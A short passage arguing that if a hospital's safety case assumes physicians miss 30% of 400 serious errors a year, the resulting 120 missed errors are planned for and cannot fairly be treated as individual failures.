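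If a hospital's safety case is based on physicians missing 30% of 400 serious errors a year, the hospital has planned for 120 missed errors, and it can't reasonably treat each one as a personal failure by the physician who signed the summary.
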